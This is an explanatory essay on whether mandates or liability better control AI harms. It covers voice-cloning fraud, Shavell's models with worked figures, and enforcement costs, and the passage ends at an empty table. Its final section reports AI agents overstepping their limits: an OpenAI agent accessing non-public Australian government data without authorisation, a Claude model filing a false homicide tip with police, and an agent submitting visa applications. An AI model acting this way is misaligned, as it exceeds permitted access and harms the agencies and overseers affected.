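# Safety mandates or liability for harm: how to control the risks of AI

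## What is the difference between a safety mandate and liability for harm?

A government that wants to limit the damage from a risky activity has two main legal tools: safety mandates and liability. A safety mandate is a legal duty that applies before any harm occurs, such as a hotel's duty to install sprinklers or a restaurant's duty to pass an inspection before it opens. Liability is a duty to pay for harm after it has happened, which the victim usually enforces by suing. Lawyers call mandates "ex ante" (before the event) and liability "ex post" (after it). Many activities fall under both. For example, a car must meet crash-safety standards before anyone may sell it, and a careless driver must pay the person he injures.

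Artificial intelligence raises the same choice mainly in two areas, synthetic media and frontier models. Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI generates or alters, including deepfakes, which falsely appear to show a real person, place or event. Legislatures have already tried both mandates and liability for synthetic media. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The balance between mandates and liability is less settled for these models, and in 2026 policymakers in Washington disagreed over whether federal law should displace state rules.

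### A cloned voice on the telephone

Voice cloning is a convenient test case because the risk is easy to grasp and people have already lost money. A user gives the software a short recording of someone speaking, and the software reads out any text in that person's voice. This saves time in audio editing and narration, but it also lets a fraudster phone people in a relative's voice.

Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), wrote to voice-cloning firms about a New York man who took around $20,000 from three New Hampshire families by persuading them that a loved one was in trouble. Victims said AI had mimicked the relative's voice, and one recalled "my son's voice full of terror". The man went to prison. The FBI put losses to all AI-related scams at $893 million for 2025, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses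 Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026).

A mandate would apply to the software company before any such call took place. A law could, for instance, require the program to check that the speaker has agreed to the cloning by showing a newly composed sentence, having the person read it aloud, and confirming that the words and the voice match. An inspector could test the product and fine a company whose check did not work, even if nobody had yet lost money. Such a rule would change current practice. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, found in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

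The effect of a mandate would depend heavily on its wording. In its *Draft Complaint* (2026) about Speechify, one of those six companies, the Consumer Federation of America alleges that the software displays a script for the speaker but never checks that anyone has read it, and otherwise relies on users ticking a box to declare that they have a right to the voice. If the advocacy group's allegations are right, a mandate that required only "a consent step" might allow the same design. A rule for American companies would also do little to stop a fraudster who uses a tool from another country.

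Liability would apply after the money was gone. The family could sue the fraudster, who may be abroad, in prison or out of funds, or the company whose software produced the voice. To win against the company, the family would have to identify it from a call they probably did not record, and persuade a court that it is responsible for what a customer did with its product.

In two recent lawsuits against AI companies over cloned voices and faces, the plaintiffs are the people whom the software copied. Two voice actors sued the voice-cloning company Lovo. *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, recounts that Lovo's employees or founders approached the actors under pseudonyms, and that the company then marketed clones of their voices as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". The ABA Journal reports a class action against X.AI, whose chatbot Grok allegedly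 turned a woman's clothed photograph into one of her in a bikini. These plaintiffs could tell whom to sue because Lovo sold the clones openly and Grok posted its images on the social network X, whereas a grandmother who answers a call from a cloned voice has no such lead.

According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 allows private suits against anyone who supplies a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without consent. A general voice-cloning service would presumably argue that its primary purpose is something else.

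If defrauded families could win such suits, each fraud would cost the company money, and the company would look for the cheapest way to reduce fraud. That might be a consent check, an identity check on customers or a filter for scripts about bail money. Liability leaves this choice to the company, while a mandate leaves it to the legislature or a regulator. Under a mandate, a company that complies gets no legal reward for doing more.

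### Forms of liability and forms of mandate

Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Suppose a voice-cloning company runs a good consent check, but a fraudster defeats it by splicing old recordings together and defrauds a family. The company owes the family nothing under negligence, but must cover their loss under strict liability.

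Courts need more information to apply negligence than strict liability, as Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). For strict liability, a court has to establish the harm and who caused it. For negligence, it must also find out what care the injurer took and decide what care would have been reasonable by weighing the cost of further precautions against the harm they would prevent. Courts cannot observe some precautions; Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Negligence gives no incentive to take such precautions, but strict liability does, because the driver pays for every accident they cause. Negligence is still the usual rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

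Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products. The defect may be a manufacturing error in a single item, an unsafe design or a missing warning. American courts generally apply strict liability to manufacturing errors. For designs, they tend to ask whether a safer alternative was available at reasonable cost, which is close to a negligence test. A voice-cloning tool without a consent check would raise a question of design, but the company might first argue that software is not a product.

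Mandates differ in how much they let the company decide. A disclosure duty requires it to give information to the public or a regulator but doesn't otherwise restrict what it does. A label is a disclosure attached to the product or content. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Laws Requiring Advertising Disclosures and NIL Consent* describes a label requirement for advertising. Anyone who makes an advertisement knowing that it contains a "synthetic performer" must conspicuously disclose this or pay $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, whether or not any viewer can show a loss.

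A standard goes further and sets what a product must do or how the company must make it. The consent check would be a standard. A licensing requirement forbids an activity until an authority approves it, as with nuclear power plants, and a ban forbids it outright.

Regulators do best with standards they can check easily. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), Shavell observes that fire codes cover sprinklers and exit signs but normally don't regulate details such as how much wood a hotel stores in its basement. By the same reasoning, a regulator could easily verify that a cloning tool has a working consent check, but would find it much harder to judge whether the company's staff look closely enough at suspicious accounts.

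### When the rule applies and who enforces it

The grid below sorts these instruments by whether the rule applies before harm or only after it, and by whether victims or officials enforce it. Shavell proposed a similar sorting that also included the type of sanction in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993).

| | Victims enforce | Officials enforce |
|---|---|---|
| **Before harm, or whether or not harm follows** | Injunctions (court orders to stop a dangerous activity) | Standards, disclosure duties, labels, licences and bans; fines for breaching them; the duty to hold insurance |
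| **After harm** | Suits for negligence, strict liability or product liability; claims on the injurer's insurance | Fines that depend on the harm done; criminal penalties for causing harm; incident reporting |

The upper row covers two moments that Shavell separates. The state can prevent an act, for example by fencing in a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it. It can also punish an act without waiting for harm, for example by fining a hotel for having no sprinklers even if it has never had a fire.

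Liability relies on victims to sue because they usually know who hurt them. Someone hit by a car or by an object from a crane can generally name the injurer, and the prospect of damages gives that person a reason to come forward. Waiting for harm also means fewer cases. Shavell guesses that courts would face at least a thousand times as many if they had to judge every dangerous act. Officials enforce safety rules where ordinary citizens cannot see or judge the danger. For example, an ordinary citizen cannot walk into a nuclear plant and would not know what to look for there.

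Several instruments fit more than one part of the grid. Regulatory fines belong in the upper row when they punish a missing label and in the lower row when their size depends on the damage. Officials can also use them where victims would struggle to sue. Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of residents received a call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. The Joint Economic Committee reports that the man behind the calls faced criminal charges and a $6 million fine from the Federal Communications Commission. A voter who stayed at home would have had trouble putting a dollar value on the loss.

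A takedown duty obliges a platform to remove content within a set time after a valid request. The victim makes the request once the content is public and some harm has happened. But the duty exists in advance, its purpose is to stop further spread, and the platform can comply without paying the victim. Under the US Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the duty. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) classes takedown duties as responses to harm, together with incident reporting, which obliges a company to tell an authority that something has gone wrong. An incident report doesn't compensate anyone, but it is useful because the authority, and perhaps a later plaintiff, can act on the information.

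Compulsory insurance combines a mandate with liability. Officials enforce the duty to hold a policy before any accident, so that there is money to compensate victims if the policyholder is liable for harm afterwards.

### Deterrence and compensation

Liability has two purposes, deterrence and compensation. A company that may have to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and the payment makes up for the victim's loss. Shavell describes the liability system as an implicit insurer for accident victims.

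A liability payment usually both deters harm and compensates the victim, but the two functions can be separated. Shavell points out that if injurers had to pay the state for the harm they caused, and victims bore their own losses, both sides would have the right incentives to be careful. Deterrence would then be complete without any compensation for victims. Conversely, a public fund could repay every defrauded family even if the voice-cloning company changed nothing.

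Mandates can prevent harm but do not by themselves compensate anyone when they fail. Curl and Rozenshtein note that developers pay first to comply with a mandate and typically pass the expense on to customers, whereas under liability the victim bears the loss first and then has to recover it through a process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain. The comparison that follows focuses mainly on deterrence because both mandates and liability aim at it. Compensation remains a reason to keep liability even where a mandate deters better.

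### Four conditions that decide between them

Neither tool is better in every case, and Shavell (1983) concluded in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both is generally better than relying on one. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he argued that the choice depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, how likely the injurer is to escape a suit, and administrative cost. An injurer can escape a suit because nobody can identify it or because the victims don't find a suit worth the trouble. If we count those as two separate conditions and consider administrative cost throughout, we have four practical conditions.

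For liability to work, someone has to detect the harm and trace it to its source. Economists use the term "probability of suit" for the chance that an injurer has to answer for the harm it causes. If one fraud in twenty is traced to the voice-cloning company, the company can expect to pay for about a twentieth of the damage, so it has little reason to prevent the rest. The Consumer Federation of America alleges that victims cannot find the person behind a Speechify clone because the company opens accounts for anyone with an email address. A mandate avoids much of this difficulty because an inspector can examine the product without knowing which calls it produced. A mandate could also make tracing easier, for example by requiring identity checks or a watermark in the audio.

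Liability also deters less when an injurer is judgment-proof, meaning that its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. A fire in a cinema can kill many people and do far more damage than the owner could pay for, and the threat of being sued for more than the owner has adds no deterrence. A fine for a missing precaution can be much smaller and still work. In Shavell's example, fire extinguishers cost $1,000, and any owner who has the $1,000 will buy them if the fine for not having them is slightly higher and sure to be imposed.

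Harm is diffuse when it falls on so many people that few or none of them find it worthwhile to sue. Police in Merrimack County, New Hampshire, investigated dozens of reports of scam calls in 2024, and one resident had paid $5,000, according to the Joint Economic Committee. A contested suit against a software company could easily cost more than that. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a regime built on liability may systematically undercompensate such groups. The lack of suits also weakens deterrence. Officials can act on the total harm to all the victims. Consumer Reports, in *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate companies that facilitate voice-cloning scams and to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals.

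The remaining condition is information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows more about a risk than another, and it can favour either tool. If a regulator does not know how dangerous an exposed electric wire is, Shavell argues, it does better to penalise the injuries that result, because they are evidence of the danger. If the regulator knows that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not, the threat of paying later will not change their behaviour, so an early restriction makes more sense unless the regulator can warn them. An AI developer will often know more about its product than any official does, which counts in favour of liability. General-purpose AI strengthens that argument, since a regulator who has to predict the harms of a technology with so many uses may write a rule that is too broad. But some harms are irreversible. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of election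 interference, where a rule made only after evidence of harm appears would be too late because the vote cannot be rerun.

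## When does a mandate beat liability in economic theory?

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984) builds a small mathematical model from three of these conditions: what the regulator knows about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, and how likely a suit is. In that model, a mandate beats liability if injurers often escape suit or own too little to pay, or if they are so alike that one rule suits them all. Liability is better if injurers differ widely and usually have to pay in full. Between these extremes, using both is best, with a weaker mandate than the regulator would choose if there were no liability.

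### Care, harm and the chance of paying

Each party in the model engages in a risky activity and decides how much to spend on care, x. Spending more lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h, which varies from party to party. A fire in a thousand-room hotel, for example, could do more harm than one in a ten-room inn. Each party knows its own h.

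The cost to society is the money spent on care, x, plus the expected harm, p(x)h. Ideal care minimises this sum. At that level, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. At lower levels it prevents more than a dollar, and at higher levels less. A party that could do more harm should therefore take more care.

Under liability, a party bases its level of care on the damages it expects to pay, which may be less than the harm. It pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability q, and it cannot pay more than its assets y. So it minimises x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. A party that could do $100,000 of harm, owns $60,000 and faces a 50% probability of suit will take as much care as if the harm were $30,000 and a suit were certain.

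The regulator knows how harm varies across the group but not how much harm any particular party could cause, so it has to set one standard, s, for everyone. Shavell assumes that every party must meet this standard before it may operate. He also assumes strict liability and risk-neutral parties, meaning that they dislike a 1% chance of losing $100,000 as much as a certain loss of $1,000.

### Five propositions

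According to Proposition 1, under liability alone a party takes ideal care only if it is certain to be sued and can pay for all the harm it does. Otherwise it takes too little. It still takes more care the more harm it could do, but only until that harm reaches the value of its assets, because it would pay nothing for any harm beyond that.

Under a mandate alone (Proposition 2), the best uniform standard is the level of care that would be ideal for a party posing the average harm. This standard makes safer parties spend too much on care, while more dangerous parties may spend too little.

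Under Proposition 3, either a mandated standard or liability can work better. If q or y is zero, liability induces no care, so a sensible standard is better. As either rises, liability works better while the standard works as well as before, so liability overtakes the standard at a single point. The standard is also better if the parties' potential harms are close enough to the average, because it is then nearly right for everyone, while imperfect liability still leads everyone to take too little care.

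Legal scholars disagree over which of these weaknesses matters more in practice. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Regulating After Harms Occur*, Kyle Logue of the University of Michigan favours acting after harm because this makes better use of what firms know about preventing it. *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* concedes that waiting yields useful information when firms differ, but argues that the social cost can be prohibitive, especially when the firms have limited liability. In Shavell's terms, Logue emphasises the spread of h, while *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* emphasises a low y.

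Proposition 4 covers joint use, where every party must meet the standard and is also liable for harm. Each party then takes the level of care required by the standard or the level induced by liability, whichever is higher. Under regulation alone, lowering the standard by a dollar leads every party to spend a dollar less on care, including the most dangerous. If liability is also in force, the more dangerous parties may already be spending more than the standard requires, so lowering it does not affect them. Only the safer parties cut back, and many of them were spending too much. The regulator should therefore set a lower standard than it would without liability, based on the average harm among only those parties that liability does not push above the standard.

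The standard should not be as low as the ideal care of the safest party. If it were, slightly more dangerous parties would take less than their own ideal care, because liability is too weak to bring them up to it. If the chance of a suit (q) or a party's assets (y) is very low, liability pushes nobody above the standard, so there is no reason to relax it. At the other extreme, where a suit is certain and every party can pay in full, liability alone leads each party to take ideal care, and the best standard is zero.

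Under Proposition 5, a mandate alone is enough when liability is very weak, liability alone is enough when it works perfectly, and using both is best in between. In the model, a well-chosen combination is never worse than either tool alone, because the regulator can always set the standard at zero or leave it unchanged. Any argument against combining them therefore has to rest on something the model omits, such as administrative cost.

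### A worked example

Shavell illustrates the propositions with an accident probability of p(x) = e^(−0.1x), so every extra $10 of care cuts the risk by about 63%. Potential harm is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000, averaging $55,000.

An extra dollar of care reduces expected harm by 0.1·e^(−0.1x)·h. Setting this equal to one dollar and solving for x gives ideal care of 10·ln(0.1h), where ln is the natural logarithm. A party that could do $10,000 of harm should spend $69.08, and one that could do $100,000 should spend $92.10. At the ideal level of care, expected harm is always $10 in this example, and the average social cost (care plus expected harm) is $94.62 per party.

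The regulator finds the best uniform standard by putting the average harm of $55,000 into the same formula, which gives $86.12. The safest party then spends $17 more than it should, and its social cost rises from $79.08 to $87.94. The most dangerous party spends $6 too little, and its social cost rises from $102.10 to $104.31. The increase in social cost is about four times as large for the safest party as for the most dangerous one, so a regulator would lower the standard if something else kept the dangerous parties careful.

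The table compares this standard with liability at three combinations of assets and probability of suit. The care levels are Shavell's, and the average costs follow from his formulas.

| Assets (y) and probability of suit (q) | Cost under liability alone | Cost under the $86.12 standard alone | Best standard in joint use | Cost under joint use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.73 | $96.13 | $70 | $94.73 |
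| $70,000 and 65% | $96.17 | $96.13 | $76 | $96.04 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $99.44 | $96.13 | $86.12 | $96.13 |

If parties have assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, liability alone comes close to the ideal. Using a $70 standard alongside liability affects only parties that could do less than about $13,000 of harm, and it saves about a tenth of a cent per party.

At $70,000 and 65%, the two tools perform almost equally well. Shavell writes that liability does better in this case, but by his formulas the standard is better by about five cents. Using both together is better than using either alone. If the regulator kept its standard at $86.12, liability would add nothing, because the threat of damages would lead even the most dangerous party to spend only $84.23. With the standard lowered to $76, parties that could do more than about $31,000 of harm spend more than the standard requires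 because of liability, and the rest spend what the standard requires.

At $60,000 and 50%, liability leads the most dangerous party to spend only $80.06 and cause $33 of expected harm instead of $10. The regulator does best to keep its standard at $86.12, since liability induces nobody to spend that much.

Choosing the right main tool matters much more in this example than getting the combination exactly right. In the third case, relying on liability costs $3.32 more per party than the standard would, whereas using both in the second case costs only eight cents less than the standard alone. A regulator that does not know q and y could impose the $86.12 standard alongside liability and be sure that the average cost would never exceed $96.13. If liability turned out to work well, this would cost up to about $1.10 more per party than the best choice. These amounts depend on numbers that Shavell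 picked for illustration, so only the pattern applies to real industries.

### What changes under negligence

The figures so far are for strict liability. Shavell says in a footnote that a negligence rule would leave the general character of his results unchanged, but it makes a big difference to the numbers in his own example. Under negligence, a party that could do $50,000 of harm and faces a 65% probability of suit spends $85.17 if it takes ideal care, and owes nothing after an accident. If it takes less than ideal care, its cheapest option is to spend $80.86 on care and expect to pay $10 in damages, for a total of $90.86. So it takes ideal care, even though 35% of victims never sue.

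By the same arithmetic, every party in the first two cases would take ideal care under negligence, and the average cost would fall to the ideal $94.62. In the third case, only parties able to do more than about $81,000 of harm would be careless. The uniform standard would still be cheaper in that case, but by about 40 cents instead of $3.32. A low probability of suit weakens negligence less than strict liability because, under negligence, a small cut in care exposes the party to damages for the whole harm.

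This works only if courts can determine ideal care for each defendant and defendants can predict what courts will demand. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) examines what happens when defendants cannot predict this. The firm in its model is certain to be sued and able to pay, so neither of Shavell's two weaknesses is present, but it learns how much care the court requires only after the accident. Spending another dollar on care then benefits the firm in two ways. It reduces expected accident costs, which matter to the firm only to the extent that a court would make it pay them, and it makes the court less likely to find the firm negligent.

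Together, these two effects can lead a firm to take too much or too little care. Suppose a firm is already taking ideal care, expected accident costs are $100, and the firm sees a 50% chance that a court would find it negligent. One more dollar of care would prevent a dollar of expected harm, of which the firm would save 50 cents. If that dollar also cut the chance of a negligence finding by one percentage point, the firm would save another $1, for a total of $1.50, and would spend more than the ideal amount. If courts were so unpredictable that the dollar cut the chance by only 0.2 points, the firm would save another 20 cents, for a total of 70 cents, and would spend less than the ideal amount.

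Kolstad and colleagues prove as a general result that firms take too much care when the legal standard is slightly uncertain and too little when it is very uncertain. They give car accidents as an example of a field where courts are predictable, and genetic engineering, which was new at the time, as one where courts are unpredictable. Firms also take too little care if they expect courts to be lenient or if additional precautions are very expensive.

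A mandate helps when firms would otherwise take too little care. Once the law sets a minimum, a firm knows that no court will accept less, so it raises its care, usually above the minimum. The best minimum is therefore below ideal care, as in Shavell's model, though for a different reason. When firms already take too much care because they fear the courts, a mandate makes the problem worse.

Kolstad and colleagues warn that their results depend on how they assume a firm revises its beliefs when it learns of the minimum. In their model, the firm rules out any legal standard below the minimum and scales up the probability of all the others in proportion. A firm that took a low minimum as a sign that courts would be lenient might reduce its care instead.

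### When the regulator knows something the parties do not

In the basic model, the parties know everything about their own risks. In an extension, Shavell splits the harm into two parts, h = h1 + h2. Only the party knows h1, which depends on its circumstances, and only the regulator knows h2, which is the same for everyone. For example, an employer might know how many of its workers handle a chemical, while the regulator knows how toxic it is. Shavell assumes that the regulator cannot tell the parties what it knows because the information is too complex or technical. If it could, the basic model would apply again.

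Under liability alone, each party acts on its own estimate of h2. A party that underestimates h2 takes even less care than a low q or y would lead it to take, while overestimating h2 leads to more care and offsets some of that shortfall. A regulator can adjust its standard to the true h2, so the case for a mandate is stronger the more the parties underestimate the danger.

In the numerical version, h1 is equally likely to be any whole number of thousands from $0 to $90,000, and h2 is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Parties have $80,000 each and face a 90% probability of suit. A regulator acting alone would set standards of $84.12, $86.12 and $87.80 for the three values of h2, and these would do worse than liability alone. Combining standards with liability makes better use of what the regulator knows. If h2 is $10,000, as the parties expect on average, the best joint standard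 is $70. If h2 is $20,000, it is $81. If h2 is zero, the regulator should impose no standard, because the parties already take more than enough care.

In this example, the regulator knows only one component of the harm, and the liability system works well. The regulator can still improve the outcome when the danger is greater than the parties think. It sets a standard that affects only the safer parties and leaves the rest to liability.

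### The cost of enforcement

None of these comparisons includes administrative cost, the remaining factor on Shavell's list. Liability has an advantage on this factor because it operates only after harm. In the basic example, Shavell puts the average probability of an accident under liability at about 0.0003 and assumes each accident costs the legal system $200, since most disputes settle. That comes to 6 cents per party, although his footnote gives 18 cents. A mandate would be cheaper to run only if checking cost less than 6 cents per party, perhaps because the regulator inspects a small random sample. In the near-tie at $70,000 and 65%, inspections costing more than about ten cents per party would put liability ahead.

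The subtitle of a 1977 article by the economist Donald Wittman describes the choice as one between "input and output monitoring". A mandate monitors inputs, such as sprinklers, and liability monitors outputs, such as fires. When the state monitors outputs, it doesn't have to predict the harm. Shavell contrasts liability with a pollution tax. The state has to set the tax before it knows how much damage the pollution will do, whereas a court can usually measure the damage before it sets the award.

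Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that random inspections reduce liability's cost advantage but do not remove it. Suppose that sprinklers cost a restaurant $2,000 and lower its long-term risk of fire from 4% to 1%, and that a fire does $100,000 of harm. Sprinklers then prevent $3,000 of expected harm, which is more than they cost. Suppose also that it costs either an inspector or a court $500 to check whether a restaurant has them.

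If an inspector visits every restaurant, enforcement costs $500 per restaurant. Under a negligence rule, a restaurant without sprinklers would face expected damages of $4,000, so it installs them. A court then investigates only if a fire still breaks out, which has a probability of 1%, so enforcement costs an average of $5 per restaurant.

If the inspector instead visits at random and fines offenders $100,000, the same amount as the damages, visiting 2% of restaurants is enough, because the expected fine then equals the $2,000 that sprinklers cost. Enforcement costs $10 per restaurant, which is far less than $500 but still twice the cost under negligence. Negligence costs less because it deters restaurants with a threat that the state seldom has to carry out. Leaving out sprinklers quadruples a restaurant's risk of fire, and with it the chance that a court will examine its conduct, while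 the chance of an inspection stays at 2% whatever the restaurant does.

Shavell proves that liability keeps its cost advantage whatever the numbers, as long as the maximum penalty is the same under both systems and at least as large as the harm. In practice, fines for a missing precaution are often much smaller than damages. With a maximum fine of $4,000, the inspector would have to visit half of all restaurants, at an average cost of $250. A legislature could instead set the fine far above the harm, and inspections could then be so rare that regulation would be cheaper.

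Shavell also assumes that a court's investigation costs no more than an inspector's. A fire may destroy the evidence and make the court's task harder. But even if each court investigation cost $5,000, the average would be $50 per restaurant, a tenth of the cost of inspecting each one.

The saving is of little use if victims rarely sue. If the probability of a lawsuit were 50%, a restaurant without sprinklers would expect to pay $2,000 in damages, the same as the cost of the sprinklers. Below 50%, it would leave them out, and liability would cost little only because it had failed to get sprinklers installed.

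Shavell concludes that courts can look closely at the details that fire codes leave out, because they examine so few cases. If hot halogen lamps set fire to a restaurant's paper decorations, for example, a court would presumably ask whether the two were too close together, although New York City's fire code apparently does not cover this. This omission doesn't mean that officials thought the lamps safe, so Shavell argues that complying with the code should not protect the restaurant from a suit.

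The enforcement argument supports waiting for harm before checking, whether the checking is done through private lawsuits or by a regulator. A regulator that investigates only after fires, and fines restaurants that had no sprinklers, would save money in the same way.

### What the model leaves out

Shavell's model treats harm as a sum of money and has only one period, so it leaves out irreversible damage and learning from early accidents. The model does cover harm too large for any injurer to pay for, and it points towards a mandate in that case. But it gives no guidance on whether to delay an activity until people know more about the danger, which is the main decision when harm may be irreversible. It also assumes that the regulator knows from the start how harm varies across the parties, which nobody may know for a new technology.

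The more recent *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) allows for learning about AI algorithms whose effects on society are very uncertain. In its model, neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough to achieve the best outcome. Testing combined with liability came close if tests were cheap, even when developers could not pay for all the harm. This result resembles Shavell's case for using regulation and liability together, except that a test replaces the standard of care.

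In a later version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a sandbox, a restricted setting for experiments. After a test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve a public release or withdraw the algorithm. In their model, this policy achieves the best outcome, but a tax equal to the expected harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe each developer's beliefs.

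Other economists ask what a regulator should do if it cannot predict how an industry will learn. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) assumes that the regulator does not know what firms will discover, how quickly, or whether they can learn at all. Under that assumption, rules without a hard quota can perform arbitrarily badly in the worst case. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a firm that learns both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. They recommend that the regulator cap how much the firm may scale up in a given time and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. This policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, and of the policies that do, it is the only one the regulator would not later want to abandon.

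Both papers judge a policy by its worst case, whereas Shavell judges it by its average cost. A regulator that worries mainly about the worst case will be more willing to impose a cap. Shavell's test seems better for harm that society could absorb and repair, but when harm could not be undone, the average may hide the outcome that matters most.

Shavell's model also leaves out innovation, because every party in it carries on its activity and decides only how careful to be. In reality, a firm may abandon a useful product because it fears lawsuits or because approval takes too long. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable court decisions discourage firms from entering a market or innovating, and that safety standards set in advance can reduce this legal risk.

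*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a firm that tests a product, decides whether to sell it, and may later withdraw it if the evidence turns bad. If the firm captures the full benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the harm from a bad one gives it the right incentives. If most of the benefit goes to others, as with a vaccine, full liability makes the firm give up too early, because it would bear all the losses but receive only part of the gains. Henry and colleagues conclude that the state should drop liability for such products and approve them leniently. For products with few benefits to others, it should keep liability to stop firms from persisting with unpromising projects.

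This result qualifies Shavell's case for using mandates and liability together. In his model, liability can only make parties more careful, and they never take more care than is ideal unless they overestimate the risk. But if a firm can abandon a valuable product, extra liability can do harm, and the best policy may include no liability.

Shavell's model leaves out politics, since its regulator wants only to minimise the total cost to society. A real regulator may want a larger budget, fear blame for a disaster more than it values a useful product, or depend on the industry for expertise and later jobs. Courts can be influenced too, and a rich defendant has more to gain from influencing a judge than an inspector, because a damages award is often much larger than a fine for a missing precaution.

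Shavell tentatively suggests that existing law nevertheless follows his model fairly well. Liability governs everyday accidents, such as a tree falling on a neighbour's garage. The owner knows more about the tree than any official could, the neighbour knows whom to sue, and the owner can usually afford the damage. Regulation is more prominent for explosives, milk and toxic substances, where the necessary precautions are well known or require expert knowledge, and the harm may be enormous or hard to trace. Many risky activities are subject to both, and the law generally treats regulatory requirements as a minimum. The match between law and model is suggestive but doesn't test the theory, because Shavell did not measure the chance of a lawsuit, injurers' assets or how much the harm varies in these fields, and he acknowledges that interest groups have also shaped the law.

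Industry lobbyists could also misuse his main result. In the model, a lower standard is justified only because liability makes the more dangerous parties do more than the standard requires. If an industry used this argument to win a lenient standard and later secured an exemption from liability, its most dangerous members would face only the lenient standard.

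## What if harm goes unnoticed, cannot be traced, or is spread over many people?

In Shavell's model, the probability of suit (q) is a single number. For an AI developer, it depends on whether anyone notices the harm, whether the victim can trace it to a particular AI model and prove that the model caused it, and whether the loss is large enough to justify a suit.

A weakness at any of these steps limits what the others can achieve. Suppose victims notice 80% of the harm a product does, trace half of what they notice, can prove causation in half of those cases, and sue in half of the cases they could win. Then q is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. If every victim with a winnable case sued, q would double to 20%. But if victims noticed only 5% of the harm, q could not exceed 5%, however easy it became to sue.

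### Four ways for a claim to fail

Some victims never learn that anything went wrong. If an AI hiring tool wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant will usually assume that a better candidate got the job.

Some victims know about their loss but not where it came from. A person who loses money to a fraudulent email cannot tell which of dozens of models wrote it, or whether a human did. Deepfakes uploaded anonymously are similarly hard to trace.

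Causation is hard to prove if several parties contributed to the harm. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open-source model. If the chatbot gives wrong health information, the company that runs it is the clearer defendant, and the American developer's legal responsibility is unsettled. The developer could blame the company's changes to the model, and the company could blame the model or the patient's description of the symptoms. The patient would also have to show that good advice would have changed the outcome. As Shavell explains, a negligent surgeon is not liable if the patient would have died anyway.

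Finally, the harm may be spread over many people. Suppose an AI shopping agent steers 200,000 customers towards slightly worse deals, and each loses $50. The total harm is $10 million, but few of them would hire a lawyer to recover $50.

### Incidents in 2026 that the victims did not notice

In several incidents in 2026, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision) did something it should not have done on a government website, and the government learned about it from the developer, usually months later.

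On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed both public and non-public files, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Documents released to parliament show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email about 36 hours later.

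Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the delay unacceptable but the impact "relatively minor", because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It then discovered that its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires in June. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that this brought the number of Australian government sites accessed to six.

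On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 told a Philadelphia police website that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The model was performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in their records, marked as spam. An Anthropic agent also submitted visa applications through the US State Department's website, one in May and nineteen in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent left some fields empty and that officials never processed the applications.

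The table gives the dates for the three incidents with a fuller public timeline.

| Incident | Agent acted | Developer found it | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
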